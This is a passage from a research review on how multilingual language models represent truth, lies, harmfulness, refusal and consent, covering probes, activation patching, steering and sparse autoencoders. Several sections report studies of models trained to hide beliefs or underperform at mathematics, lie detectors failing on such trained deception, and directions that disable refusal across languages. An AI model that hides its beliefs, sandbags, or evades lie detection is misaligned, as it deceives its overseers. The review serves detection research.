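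The other languages may have overtaken English in this respect partly because they received tuning that English did not. For each language, Ahmad and colleagues tried the correction at 12 to 27 layers, measured AUROC on labelled claims and kept the best layer. They then repeated the search for a second and a third layer. Fitting the rotation requires only translations, but this search also requires claims labelled as true or false. A fairer comparison would run the same search in English, with rotations fitted between two sets of English paraphrases.

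It is also unclear how well RoSh would work without truth labels. Applying a rotation at a layer other than the one it was fitted for reduced AUROC to 0.793, below that of the uncorrected models, so a rotation has to match its layer. But a developer could choose a layer without labels, for example the one where the rotation retrieves the most translations, and then both fit and apply the rotation there. This result doesn't show how well that would work.

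Ahmad and colleagues used 570 claims to measure the angle between the truth direction and the direction the model uses for its answer. It was close to 90 degrees in every language, including English, where the models do well, and unrelated directions give the same angle. The researchers therefore dropped the simpler explanation in an earlier version of the work, that this near-right angle accounted for the failure outside English, and compared AUROCs instead.

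### What the claims test

All 1,500 claims that Ahmad and colleagues use come from 18 encyclopedic templates, such as "X shares border with Y", although they describe the claims as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. More than 90% are about geography. The templates also leave nouns in their dictionary form, which is ungrammatical in Polish. Some of the English lead could therefore come from these grammatical errors rather than from how the model represents Polish.

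None of the templates is negated, so a model could do well by representing only which names go together, such as "Colorado" and "Wyoming". A rotation that mapped these associations from Arabic to English would improve the scores even if it did not map a representation of truth.

RoSh also isn't the held-out concept test, because the sentences used to fit the rotation are true and false claims. The control with mismatched claims has the same weakness as Bosco and Srinivasan's control for harmfulness, since it also pairs true claims with false ones. Mismatching claims only within the same template and truth value would avoid this.

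The method does work on other collections of factual questions. On one called KLAR, it raised the accuracy of three 8-billion-parameter models in Arabic, Dutch, Russian and Chinese by 5.6 percentage points on average. The closest existing method, which uses small neural networks to align languages, gained 0.4 points, but on a different split of the data.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the first tokenizer they used for DeepSeek silently deleted all non-Latin script, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt became the same empty text. The AUROC in Chinese was 0.501, as if the model knew nothing in Chinese, but it rose to 0.855 with a working tokenizer. This mistake is easy to make in any multilingual experiment, and converting every prompt to tokens and back quickly reveals it.

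### Faithful answers in mixed Hindi and English

Many people mix languages when they type. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) studies Hinglish, which combines Hindi and English within a sentence. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. Singh trained probes on the Hindi or English answers to predict whether an answer was faithful to the passage, then tested them on Hinglish. AUROC was 0.876 to 0.939 for the English-trained probes and 0.939 to 0.991 for the Hindi-trained ones.

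These scores say less about truth than they seem to, because of how Singh labelled the answers. An answer counts as faithful if it shares enough words with a reference answer. The measure is F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that are in the reference (*P*) with the share of the reference's words that are in the answer (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An answer counts as faithful if its F1 against the reference is at least 0.5. If the reference is "New Delhi", the wrong answer "Old Delhi" has *P* = *R* = ½ and an F1 of 0.5, so it counts as faithful. The right answer written in Hindi script scores 0 and counts as a hallucination.

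By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B was faithful in 86% of its English answers and 24% of its Hindi and Hinglish ones. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 82% in English to 3% in Hindi and 6% in Hinglish, and Mistral 7B fell from 61% to under 1% in both. Mistral probably found the answer in the passage more often than that. It may often have answered in English when the reference was in Hindi. If so, the probe could score well just by detecting the language of the answer.

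The labels are also unbalanced. Only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers were labeled faithful, and at most 22 of its Hinglish answers were. Yet Singh's best AUROC, 0.991, comes from a probe trained on the Hindi answers and tested on the Hinglish ones. With 22 faithful answers, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.045.

Singh made the Hinglish test set by replacing up to 40% of the content words in the Hindi passages and questions with English ones from a dictionary. The Hindi training data therefore included the original version of every test question. This may be why Hindi-trained probes did better than English-trained ones, and often better than probes trained on Hinglish itself.

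Some probes used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything that could be false, and still reached 0.876 to 0.953. They may have been detecting which questions were difficult. In Mistral, one of them scored 0.939 at layer 2, which suggests an even simpler cue, such as the length or form of the question. Singh's results are a reason to expect a monitor for unreliable answers to work on mixed text, but they are weak evidence that a truth direction does.

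The best-supported conclusion about truth itself comes from RoSh. In languages with plenty of training text, models encode more about simple facts than their answers show, and aligning the activations with English makes some of this information usable. It is still unclear whether the languages share a representation of truth or only associations between names. A researcher could test this by fitting the rotation used for alignment on sentences about other subjects, then applying it to facts and their negations.

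### Lies in five languages

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model, about capital cities in English, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Nyoma summarised each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations from 48 neutral English prompts. A probe trained on these 48 numbers to distinguish lies from honest answers in English separated them perfectly in each of the other four languages, with an AUROC of 1.000.

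Nyoma used a short, direct question to get an honest answer. To get a lie, Nyoma told the model that it was playing a fiction game in which the true answer was wrong, and that it should stay in character. A request for fiction therefore precedes every lie and no honest answer. A probe that detects such requests would get a perfect score without representing dishonesty. Translating the prompts doesn't remove this cue, because the Russian prompt includes the same request.

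Nyoma checked whether the probe was using prompt length. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler, from an average of 43 tokens to 73, to make them as long as the others, and the AUROC stayed at 1.000. That rules out length, but the filler doesn't mention a game. Padding can also cause problems. When Nyoma applied it to a probe transferred from Qwen to another model, Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the ranking was reversed.

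A text-only classifier is usually a good check for surface cues, but it would miss this one. Trained on English prompts, it would learn words like "game" and "fiction", find almost none of them in Russian and score close to 0.5. The probe would then seem to have found something deeper than wording, even though it can use the language model's representation of what the instruction means, in any language the model understands.

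Nyoma also elicited lies with a bluffing game, in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families, so they aren't just detecting one template. But both games tell the model to say something false, and Nyoma doesn't report this test across languages.

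Another of Nyoma's experiments suggests that the direction represents fiction. Adding it to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions produced no plausible lies in eight attempts. At high strength, it produced made-up answers, such as "Snowfall" for Mount Everest.

These answers may not be lies. A story in which Paris isn't the capital of France doesn't deceive the user who asked for it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) also points out that role-play may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case it isn't saying anything it believes to be false.

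### When lie detectors fail in English

Lie detectors often fail even when the language doesn't change. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions while the models played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, the false answers followed a character prompt and the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt, so a detector could tell them apart by the prompt alone, as in Nyoma's experiment. In the second test, both true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

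A third test checked whether the probes were detecting obedience. For example, one prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
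| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

With different prompts, all six probes seem to work. With the same prompt, two of them fall below 0.5, so they score the false answers as more honest than the true ones. In the obedience test, five of the six usually give a higher score to the wrong answer that follows the instruction.

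The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data includes cases where the model is told to give a wrong answer, so that obeying conflicts with telling the truth. They designed the probe with the third test in mind, so its perfect score there is unsurprising, but its 0.976 in the second test is good evidence that better training data helps. The second test could easily be repeated in several languages, and it is the one most needed to check Nyoma's result.

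Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on pairs of instructions, one asking for honesty and one for deception, and tested them on ten English datasets. A standard pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but this overstates what a developer could achieve, because the researchers chose each pair after seeing the results.

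Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 3%. This complicates comparisons between languages, because a translator may render "deceptive" with a word closer to "fraudulent" or "misleading" and so produce a probe for a different kind of deception. If an English probe then fails on Swahili lies, the cause could be a difference in the kind of lie rather than the language.

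Detectors also do worse on lies that come from training instead of a prompt. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models to hide a belief or behaviour, such as underperforming at mathematics. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers. A probe based on honest and deceptive instructions fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe that uses the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

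Their study also shows how a second language can help establish what a model believes. One model had learned to treat the user as female but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked in English, it denied knowing. But when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, which marks gender, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form.

There is still no good evidence that a model represents lying in the same way in two languages. Nyoma's result shows that the model recognises, in five languages, an instruction to make something up. This is useful but much less surprising than a shared representation of lying would be.

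A proper test would put true and false answers after the same prompt in each language, keep the kind of deception fixed, and check separately in each language which claims the model judges true. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, of the claims that the models judged correctly in English, they misjudged 16% in other languages, so a false answer about one of those claims might be a lie in English but an honest mistake in Turkish.

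## Testing whether the model uses what it shares

A probe can detect a concept from a part of the activation that has no effect on what the model does. Suppose the imaginary model gives every harmful English request the activation (5, 4) and every harmless one (1, 0), and refuses whenever the first number is above 3. A probe that uses only the second number separates the requests perfectly. But changing that number from 4 to 0 doesn't stop the refusal, while changing the first from 5 to 1 does. If harmful Swahili requests had the activation (1, 4), the English probe would still detect them, but the model would answer them.

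Researchers change activations while the model runs to find out which ones affect its output. They can copy an activation from a run in one language into a run in another (activation patching) or add a direction to the activations (steering).

### Copying activations between languages

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, selected multiple-choice reading questions that a model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They replaced the activation at the last token of the failing prompt with the one from the successful prompt, at a single layer each time. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy in the weaker language was 10% without replacement, 22% with replacement at layer 16 and 71% with replacement at layer 17.

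The most important control copied an activation from a different question. This gave an accuracy of 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. Because the model had answered only 10% of these questions correctly, anything that randomized its answers would raise accuracy to about 25%. Only the improvement beyond that shows that the copied activation contained the answer.

Even then, the activation may have contained little more than the letter of the chosen option. Qian and Scherrer also tested translation, where there is no letter to copy, and found a much smaller gain. At layer 17, copying the activation from the same sentence raised translation quality by 1.8 points on a variant of chrF, and copying it from a different sentence lowered quality by 2.4 points.

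They also found a difference that was easy to see in the activations but had little effect on the output language when copied. Around layer 24, a set of 50 directions accounted for more than 90% of the difference between the average activations for translating into Norwegian Nynorsk and into Swedish. The same was true of Ukrainian and Russian. Yet copying the activation at that layer switched the language in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% without copying. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the difference, because it may choose the language using activations at other tokens.

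### A shared concept space or an English-centred one

Two main accounts describe how a model handles many languages. In the first, the model converts text in any language into language-neutral concepts, works with those, and expresses the result in the output language. In the second, the intermediate concepts belong to the language that dominated its training, usually English.

Some of the best evidence for shared concepts comes from attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens and called them concept induction heads. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt asking for a translation from Spanish to Italian and another asking for one from Japanese to Chinese. When they copied the outputs of 80 of these heads from the first prompt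 into the second, the model tended to write the first prompt's word in Chinese, such as the Chinese word for "child" when the Spanish word meant "child".

Feucht and colleagues also copied the outputs of a different set of heads, which carry information about the task, from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one. This had the opposite effect, as the model kept the word it was translating but wrote it in English. The model therefore handles a word's meaning at least partly separately from the output language. These tests cover single words with clear translations, so they are weaker evidence about concepts like harm.

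In 2025, Anthropic traced which internal features activate one another when Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language. They triggered a representation of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Larger models had more circuitry shared between languages.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the antonym test on Llama 3.1 8B. In the early and middle layers, it found neurons that track the word's meaning in any language. Neurons that track the language itself appeared throughout the model and were most common near the output. The paper classified these neurons by AUROC, which measures what they track but not what effect they have.

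Schut and colleagues provide the main evidence for an English-centred space. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate activation to see which word it would produce. When four models wrote in Mandarin, English equivalents of their words often appeared at intermediate layers. This happened for 41% of words in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual model, and 71% in Gemma 2 27B, the least multilingual. It was most common for nouns and verbs.

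The appearance of English words doesn't prove that a model translates through English. Wendler and colleagues saw a similar pattern in earlier work and concluded that the concept space is language-neutral but lies closer to English words than to words in other languages.

The steering tests by Schut and colleagues are more direct evidence. The researchers tried to steer the models towards 72 target words and counted an attempt as successful if the generated sentence contained the word and the text didn't break down. English vectors generally worked best.

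But English vectors could also work better in a neutral space if English examples gave longer or less noisy vectors for the same direction. Comparing vectors of equal length and measuring how consistent each one is would help rule this out.

The two accounts may both be partly right. Schut and colleagues suggest that a model may encode a concept in a language-neutral form but use an English-centred form when it writes. Qian and Scherrer found that content and output language become fixed at different layers. In Gemma 3 4B, copying activations from prompts that asked for an English translation switched most outputs to English from about layer 16, whichever sentence the activations came from. The content of those prompts began to transfer at layer 17. Most other output languages transferred only around layers 22 to 24.

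They found the same order in Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, although the stages were less distinct in Llama. They call the early signal an English default, but it may partly represent an instruction, since the copied activations came from prompts that asked for English. Still, the model seems to select English much earlier than most other languages, even though the content may be shared.

### Steering towards figurative language

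Steering experiments need at least three controls. The first is a random direction of the same length, because any large enough change to the activations can alter the output. The second is the target language's own direction, which shows how much steering can achieve in that language. If steering with that direction fails, the failure of an English direction is not evidence that the two languages represent the concept differently. The third is a check that the steered output is still fluent, because nonsense can count as a success when the aim is to stop harmful answers.

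In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used all three. They studied idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in six languages and four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each figure of speech, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation of literal image captions from that of figurative sentences in the same language. They then asked the models to continue other captions and counted how often the result contained the intended figure.

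Directions from other languages raised the average rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. Of 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure, 233 showed a statistically significant increase and 6 a significant decrease. Metaphor increased most, by 17.2 percentage points, and sarcasm least, by 1.0. For Qwen 3 8B, the rates averaged over the figures of speech were:

| Language of the text | No steering | Random direction | Own direction | Other languages' directions |
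|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 13.8% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| German | 7.8% | 7.6% | 20.2% | 27.2% |
| Spanish | 5.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% | 19.4% |
| Chinese | 14.7% | 15.0% | 28.0% | 24.1% |
| Italian | 7.6% | 8.2% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

A useful summary is the gain from other languages' directions divided by the gain from the language's own. For Chinese, this is (24.1 − 14.7) / (28.0 − 14.7), or 71%. For German, it is 156%, so a language's own direction does not set an upper limit on the gain. The German directions for metaphor and irony came from only 200 examples of each kind, compared with up to 500 elsewhere, which may have made them noisier. In English, the other languages' directions also gave a larger gain than the English one, which would be unexpected if the model handled these figures of speech in an English-centred space.

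Liu and colleagues also tested which part of a language's direction produces its effect. For each language, they averaged the directions from the other languages. This average did at least as well as the language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. They then removed the part of the language's own direction that was parallel to the average and rescaled the remainder to the original length. The remainder did worse than the full direction in all 24 combinations. Much of the effect therefore comes from a component that the languages share.

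That component may not be specific to one figure of speech. Because the literal examples were image captions, the directions also include the difference between captions and livelier writing. When Liu and colleagues steered with directions for the other figures of speech, the intended figure still became more common on average. Replacing the captions with literal sentences from the figurative datasets preserved the average gains, though the gains varied by figure. The evidence therefore supports a shared direction for expressive writing more strongly than it supports separate shared directions for metaphor and irony.

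Steering made the text less coherent on average, but the share of outputs that were both coherent and figurative increased in all four models.

### When the model knows the language poorly

The Bengali results show how a model's weak ability in a language can limit steering. Even when the prompt asked for a figure of speech, Qwen 3 8B produced one in only 20.8% of Bengali texts, compared with 61.1% for Ministral 3 8B. Steering also worked better in Ministral, where directions from other languages raised the Bengali rate from 8.3% to 13.3% and the Bengali direction raised it to 20.6%.

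Sentiment steering shows a similar limit even though the directions in different languages are nearly parallel. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* builds its directions from lists of positive and negative words. It counts a text as a success only if it has both the intended sentiment and the right language. With a direction that combines 11 languages, the success rates for five of them were:

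| Model | English | Indonesian | Hausa | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 82.0% | 58.9% | 37.9% | 27.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 45.1% | 46.8% | 2.1% | 9.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 37.0% | 9.6% | 4.2% | 5.9% |

One possible reason for the failures is that the same steering vector is too strong for some languages. In Gemma, the vector was about 2.5 times the typical length measured for Javanese, and at full strength the text became incoherent. A vector made from English words alone worked less well for several languages. In Basque, for example, Gemma's success rate was 54.7% with the English vector and 60.7% with the combined one. Since the directions are so similar, their lengths may explain the difference.

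But the main results don't include each language's own direction, so the low score in Sundanese could mean that the direction was wrong, that it was added too strongly or that the model writes poor Sundanese. Safety experiments have the same problem. Aziz and colleagues added a harmfulness direction, and Qwen still answered most of the Amharic requests that their classifier had flagged, perhaps partly because its Amharic is weak.

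### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the many differences that a difference of means combines. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding together a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. In its basic form, it computes

**h** = ReLU(*W*₁**x** + **b**₁)

**x̂** = *W*₂**h** + **b**₂

Here **x** is the activation, **h** lists how strongly each feature is active, and **x̂** is the rebuilt activation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of *W*₂ are the feature directions. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be three times the first direction plus four times the second, or five times the third. Training favours the latter because it uses only one feature.

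In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Llama 3.2 1B that are active mainly in one of 15 languages. They found 540 among about two million, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features active in nine or more of the languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. Strengthening the features for one language could make the model write in that language, so these features influence the output language as well as tracking the input.

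However, if changing a dictionary's features has no effect, the dictionary may be missing a direction that matters. When Qian and Scherrer added the whole difference between two average activations, or copied an activation outright, 76% to 97% of outputs switched to English. When they changed only the few features they had identified with the two languages, 0% to 5% switched.

### Safety features and language identity

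If the features that control safety also carry information about language, changing them could make a model answer in the wrong language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They translated English questions about potentially harmful uses of technology into seven other languages with Google Translate, then labelled the models' answers as harmful or harmless. For each language and layer, they selected the five features that best predicted harmful answers, the five that best predicted harmless ones and the five that best identified the language.

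Their "harm features" therefore predict whether the model will give a harmful answer, which is closer to refusal than to harmfulness. They also measured these features at the last token of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found that models represent refusal.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar measured what they call entanglement by taking each harm feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the five language features and averaging the five results. If one feature is in both lists and the rest are unrelated, the score is 0.2. In the last third of the layers, the score averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. It was highest for Hindi in Qwen, at 0.57. In Gemma, the score was only about 0.1.

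They also compared safety features between languages and found that English had the least in common with the others. This is consistent with the nearly parallel refusal directions that Wang and colleagues found, because a direction can be spread over many features, so two languages can share it even if their top five features differ.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar then removed Llama's harm features while it answered a second set of harmful prompts:

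| Language | Entanglement | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | Drop in share of text in the right language | Fully fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.18 | 12.2% | 5.1% | 4 points | 92.6% |
| Arabic | 0.33 | 20.9% | 13.6% | 11 points | 88.2% |
| Chinese | 0.41 | 28.5% | 21.7% | 23 points | 80.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.47 | 26.5% | 19.6% | 20 points | 80.0% |

As predicted, the share of answers in the right language generally fell more for languages with higher entanglement, although Chinese and Vietnamese are in the wrong order. The safety gain is less certain, because the models that judged the answers were told to count incoherent text as safe. In all four languages, the share of answers that were not fully fluent is at least as large as the fall in harmful answers. Most of these answers may have had only minor flaws, but broken text could explain part of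 the gain.

Incoherent answers can't explain all of the results. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar strengthened harm features in Gemma, harmful answers in Arabic rose from 4.7% to 8.8%, whereas incoherence would have lowered that figure. In Qwen, removing harm features cut harmful answers in Hindi from 50.9% to 19.6%, a fall of 31 points, but only 21% of the answers were less than fully fluent.

The clearest evidence of entanglement comes from an experiment on Qwen that replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones and removed the Vietnamese features for harmless answers. The share of text in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. In the paper's example, the model refuses a Vietnamese request in Chinese. A second swap at the same layer used safety features that had little similarity to the language features. The model kept writing in Vietnamese, and harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 17.2%,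 compared with 15.6% in the first swap.

It is unclear why harmful answers became rarer in either version. Removing features that predict harmless answers and adding features that predict harmful ones should both have made harmful answers more common. Removing the Vietnamese harm features may have outweighed these effects, or the changes may have disrupted the answers.

One helpful control is to change randomly chosen features by the same amount. These random changes can also affect the output language. In one of Qian and Scherrer's translation tests, removing features specific to the sentence left 86% of outputs in the intended language, while removing the same amount from random features left only 10%.

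The other is to replace the activation with its rebuilt version without changing any features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's interventions used rebuilt activations, which captured about 78% of the variance in Llama's activations. If the autoencoder rebuilds Chinese less accurately than English, this alone could make the model respond in the wrong language more often in Chinese.

### From interventions to the six claims

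Interventions are the most direct way to test the fifth claim, that a concept has the same causal role in every language. Adding a direction shows whether it can produce a behaviour, while removing it shows whether the behaviour normally depends on it. A good test adds and removes each language's direction in every other language, and compares the effects with those of random directions and the language's own direction. For a safety-related concept, the refusal experiments by Wang and colleagues come closest to this test, since directions from several languages disabled refusal in others.

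Equal effects don't establish the third claim, that the directions are parallel. If the English and Swahili directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 units of the English one moves an activation 3 units along the Swahili one. If only movement along the Swahili direction matters, this has the same effect as adding 3 units of the Swahili direction. A researcher who chooses the best strength for each direction separately could therefore conclude that the two work equally well. Plotting the effect against the strength for each direction would reveal the difference.

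Interventions can support the fourth claim, that the representations match after rotation, only if the researcher rotates the activations before inserting them. Zhou and colleagues did this with facts about countries in separately trained models.

These tests can't establish the sixth claim, that the model draws the same boundary as speakers of each language, because a direction taken from English examples could control refusal equally well wherever those speakers would put the boundary.

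## Consent and moral judgement, where words may not match

No published study appears to have examined how language models represent consent in more than one language. The closest studies cover how people judge consent, how models judge it in English, and how models' moral judgements change with the language.

Consent is harder to test than harmfulness because it is a relation between people rather than a property of a sentence. Whether "Ana said yes" describes consent depends on who agreed, what they agreed to, how free they were to refuse and what they knew. If Ana agrees to lend Luis her car, she hasn't agreed to lend him her motorbike, and she can't agree on Marta's behalf. A model can recognise many harmful requests from their topic alone, but it can't recognise the absence of consent that way.

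### What people count as consent

On the standard philosophical account, people consent only if they agree freely, knowingly and competently, so threats and lies both invalidate consent. Most Americans seem to disagree about lies. In one experiment from *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020), respondents read about a married man who gets a woman to sleep with him by saying he is single, although he knows she refuses to sleep with married men. In another version, he threatens to reveal her secret. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated her consent at 76 on average after the lie and 31 after the threat. A separate group had rated the two acts as about equally wrong (92 and 91), so general disapproval doesn't explain the difference.

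People treat consent obtained by deception differently from consent freely given, at least in some settings. Sommers described a surgeon who corrects a bunion while the patient is under anaesthetic for another operation, knowing that the patient doesn't want it corrected if she has to pay. The average consent rating was 8 when the patient had refused outright and 42 when she had agreed because the surgeon lied about her insurance. Participants disagreed sharply about the second case. The standard deviation was 43, which is only possible on this scale if many answers were near 0 or 100.

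In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated another of Sommers's experiments with eight language models. A customer buys something he doesn't need in order to earn reward points. The shop assistant lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. The models answered in the role of 202 invented people, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
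|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered, people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered, models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Consent, people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Consent, models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

Both people and models judged that the lie about points mattered more to the customer but left his consent more intact. Seven of the eight models showed this pattern for consent, but all of them attributed much less consent than people did. Arbel suggests that safety training may have made the models cautious about consent, but the experiment can't confirm this. Sommers's results may also have been in the models' training data.

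Sommers's explanation is that a lie undermines consent when it concerns the essence of what someone agrees to. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) later looked for a way to identify that essence without asking about consent. A linguistic test built on the word "by" predicted people's consent judgements, but one built on the phrase "basically doing" did not. To use the "by" test in another language, a researcher would have to find an equivalent construction and check that it works.

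Sommers surveyed only adults in the United States. Speakers of other languages, or English speakers elsewhere, may treat lies and threats differently, so a consent test needs its own labels.

### Words without an equivalent

A lexical gap occurs when one language has a single word for a concept and another doesn't. English, for example, has no native word for *Schadenfreude*, the German term for pleasure at someone else's misfortune. A mismatch is less obvious when one language divides a concept more finely than the other. German civil law distinguishes *Einwilligung*, consent given beforehand, from *Genehmigung*, approval given afterwards. A translator who uses either word for "consent" specifies when it was given, which the English word leaves open.

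In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen tried to find words without a single-word translation automatically. They used Korean and English adjectives for emotions. Most had a single-word translation, but bilingual researchers had already identified 19 Korean and 27 English words that did not. Jung and colleagues put each word into the sentence "I am X" or its Korean equivalent and took its embedding from a bilingual model. They then measured its similarity to the nearest word in the other language with CSLS, the measure that corrects for hubs. If a word has no equivalent, even its nearest neighbour should be fairly far away.

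They repeated this with different models, layers and training words, giving 4,000 embedding spaces in each direction. Gap words tended to be farther from their nearest neighbour in 94% of the spaces for Korean words and 97% for English ones. A classifier that combined these distances had an AUROC of 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. It found 18 of the 19 Korean gaps and 26 of the 27 English ones, missing only "lovesick" in English, but it also flagged some words that have translations.

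Rotating one language's embeddings onto the other's didn't help the classifier find more gaps. When it also used the rotated embeddings, it found 17 Korean gaps and 23 English ones. Jung and colleagues fitted each rotation on fewer than 200 word pairs, which may have been too few. Their models also learned both languages together, which makes a rotation less necessary.

Researchers have tried the method on only one language pair and one subject, but it would be an easy first step for studying consent. They could collect words for agreeing, allowing and promising in two languages, then ask bilingual speakers about the words that have no close neighbour in the other language.

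### Which meanings align

A word and its standard translation can still differ in meaning. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) measured this for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using word embeddings trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. They found each word's nearest neighbours, translated them, and checked whether the translations had the same pattern of similarities.

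In English, for example, the words closest to "beautiful" were "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). Their French translations had similarities to "beau" of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. For these three neighbours alone, the correlation between the two lists is about 0.16. The full measure uses more neighbours and averages the results of starting from each language.

Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. Verbs, conjunctions and prepositions aligned worst. "Dog" scored 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "move" 0.14. Even embeddings from two collections of English text had an average alignment of only 0.53, so these scores are not as low as they look. Thompson and colleagues suggest that number and kinship words align well because a few dimensions, such as size, gender or generation, organise each group.

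Consent has no such simple system around it, and people often express it with verbs such as "agree", "let" and "allow". This is only a weak reason to expect poorer alignment. The scores correlated at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar 201 Dutch and English translations are, so they are a rough guide to any single word.

The evidence is also mixed on whether abstract meanings vary more than concrete ones. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between concreteness and variation, while *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis and colleagues, 2023) found that concrete meanings vary less across 35 languages. Both studies found that meanings differ more between more distant cultures. Thompson and colleagues still found this after controlling for geography and the history of the languages.

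A test of consent can avoid part of this problem by describing situations instead of naming the concept. "Luis threatened to reveal her secret unless she agreed" is easier to translate faithfully than "her consent was invalid". But speakers of different languages can understand a situation in the same way and still judge it differently, and a model's judgements can also differ between languages even when it represents the situation in the same way.

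### Similar moral reasoning, different verdicts

A model can represent a moral distinction in two languages without giving the same verdicts in both. Xu and colleagues used only the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to identify the better example in pairs about duty. Their accuracy was 97.5% in English, 91% in Chinese and 69% in Swahili, so the Chinese activations contained at least some of the information behind the English labels. Studies of other models have found that moral verdicts differ between English and Chinese. No study has measured both representations and verdicts in the same model, so the evidence for shared geometry with different verdicts is indirect.

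Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, asked why verdicts differ. They gave models personal dilemmas and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly. In the usual experiment, a Chinese dilemma comes with Chinese reasoning, so one can't tell which of the two changed the verdict. Li and colleagues therefore also tested mixed combinations. Suppose a model blames the narrator in these shares of cases:

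| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 40% | 32% |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 38% | 30% |

The matched combinations, 40% and 30%, differ by 10 points. The full table shows that 8 of those points come from changing the language of the reasoning and 2 from changing the language of the dilemma.

Across 847 dilemmas posted on Reddit, changing the reasoning language of nine real models moved the share by 7.2 points on average, and changing the dilemma's language moved it by 3.5. The results for 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection were almost the same, at 6.9 and 3.3 points. The effect varied widely by model. Ernie, a Chinese model, shifted by more than 20 points when the reasoning language changed, while Claude Sonnet 4 shifted by less than 3 when either language changed.

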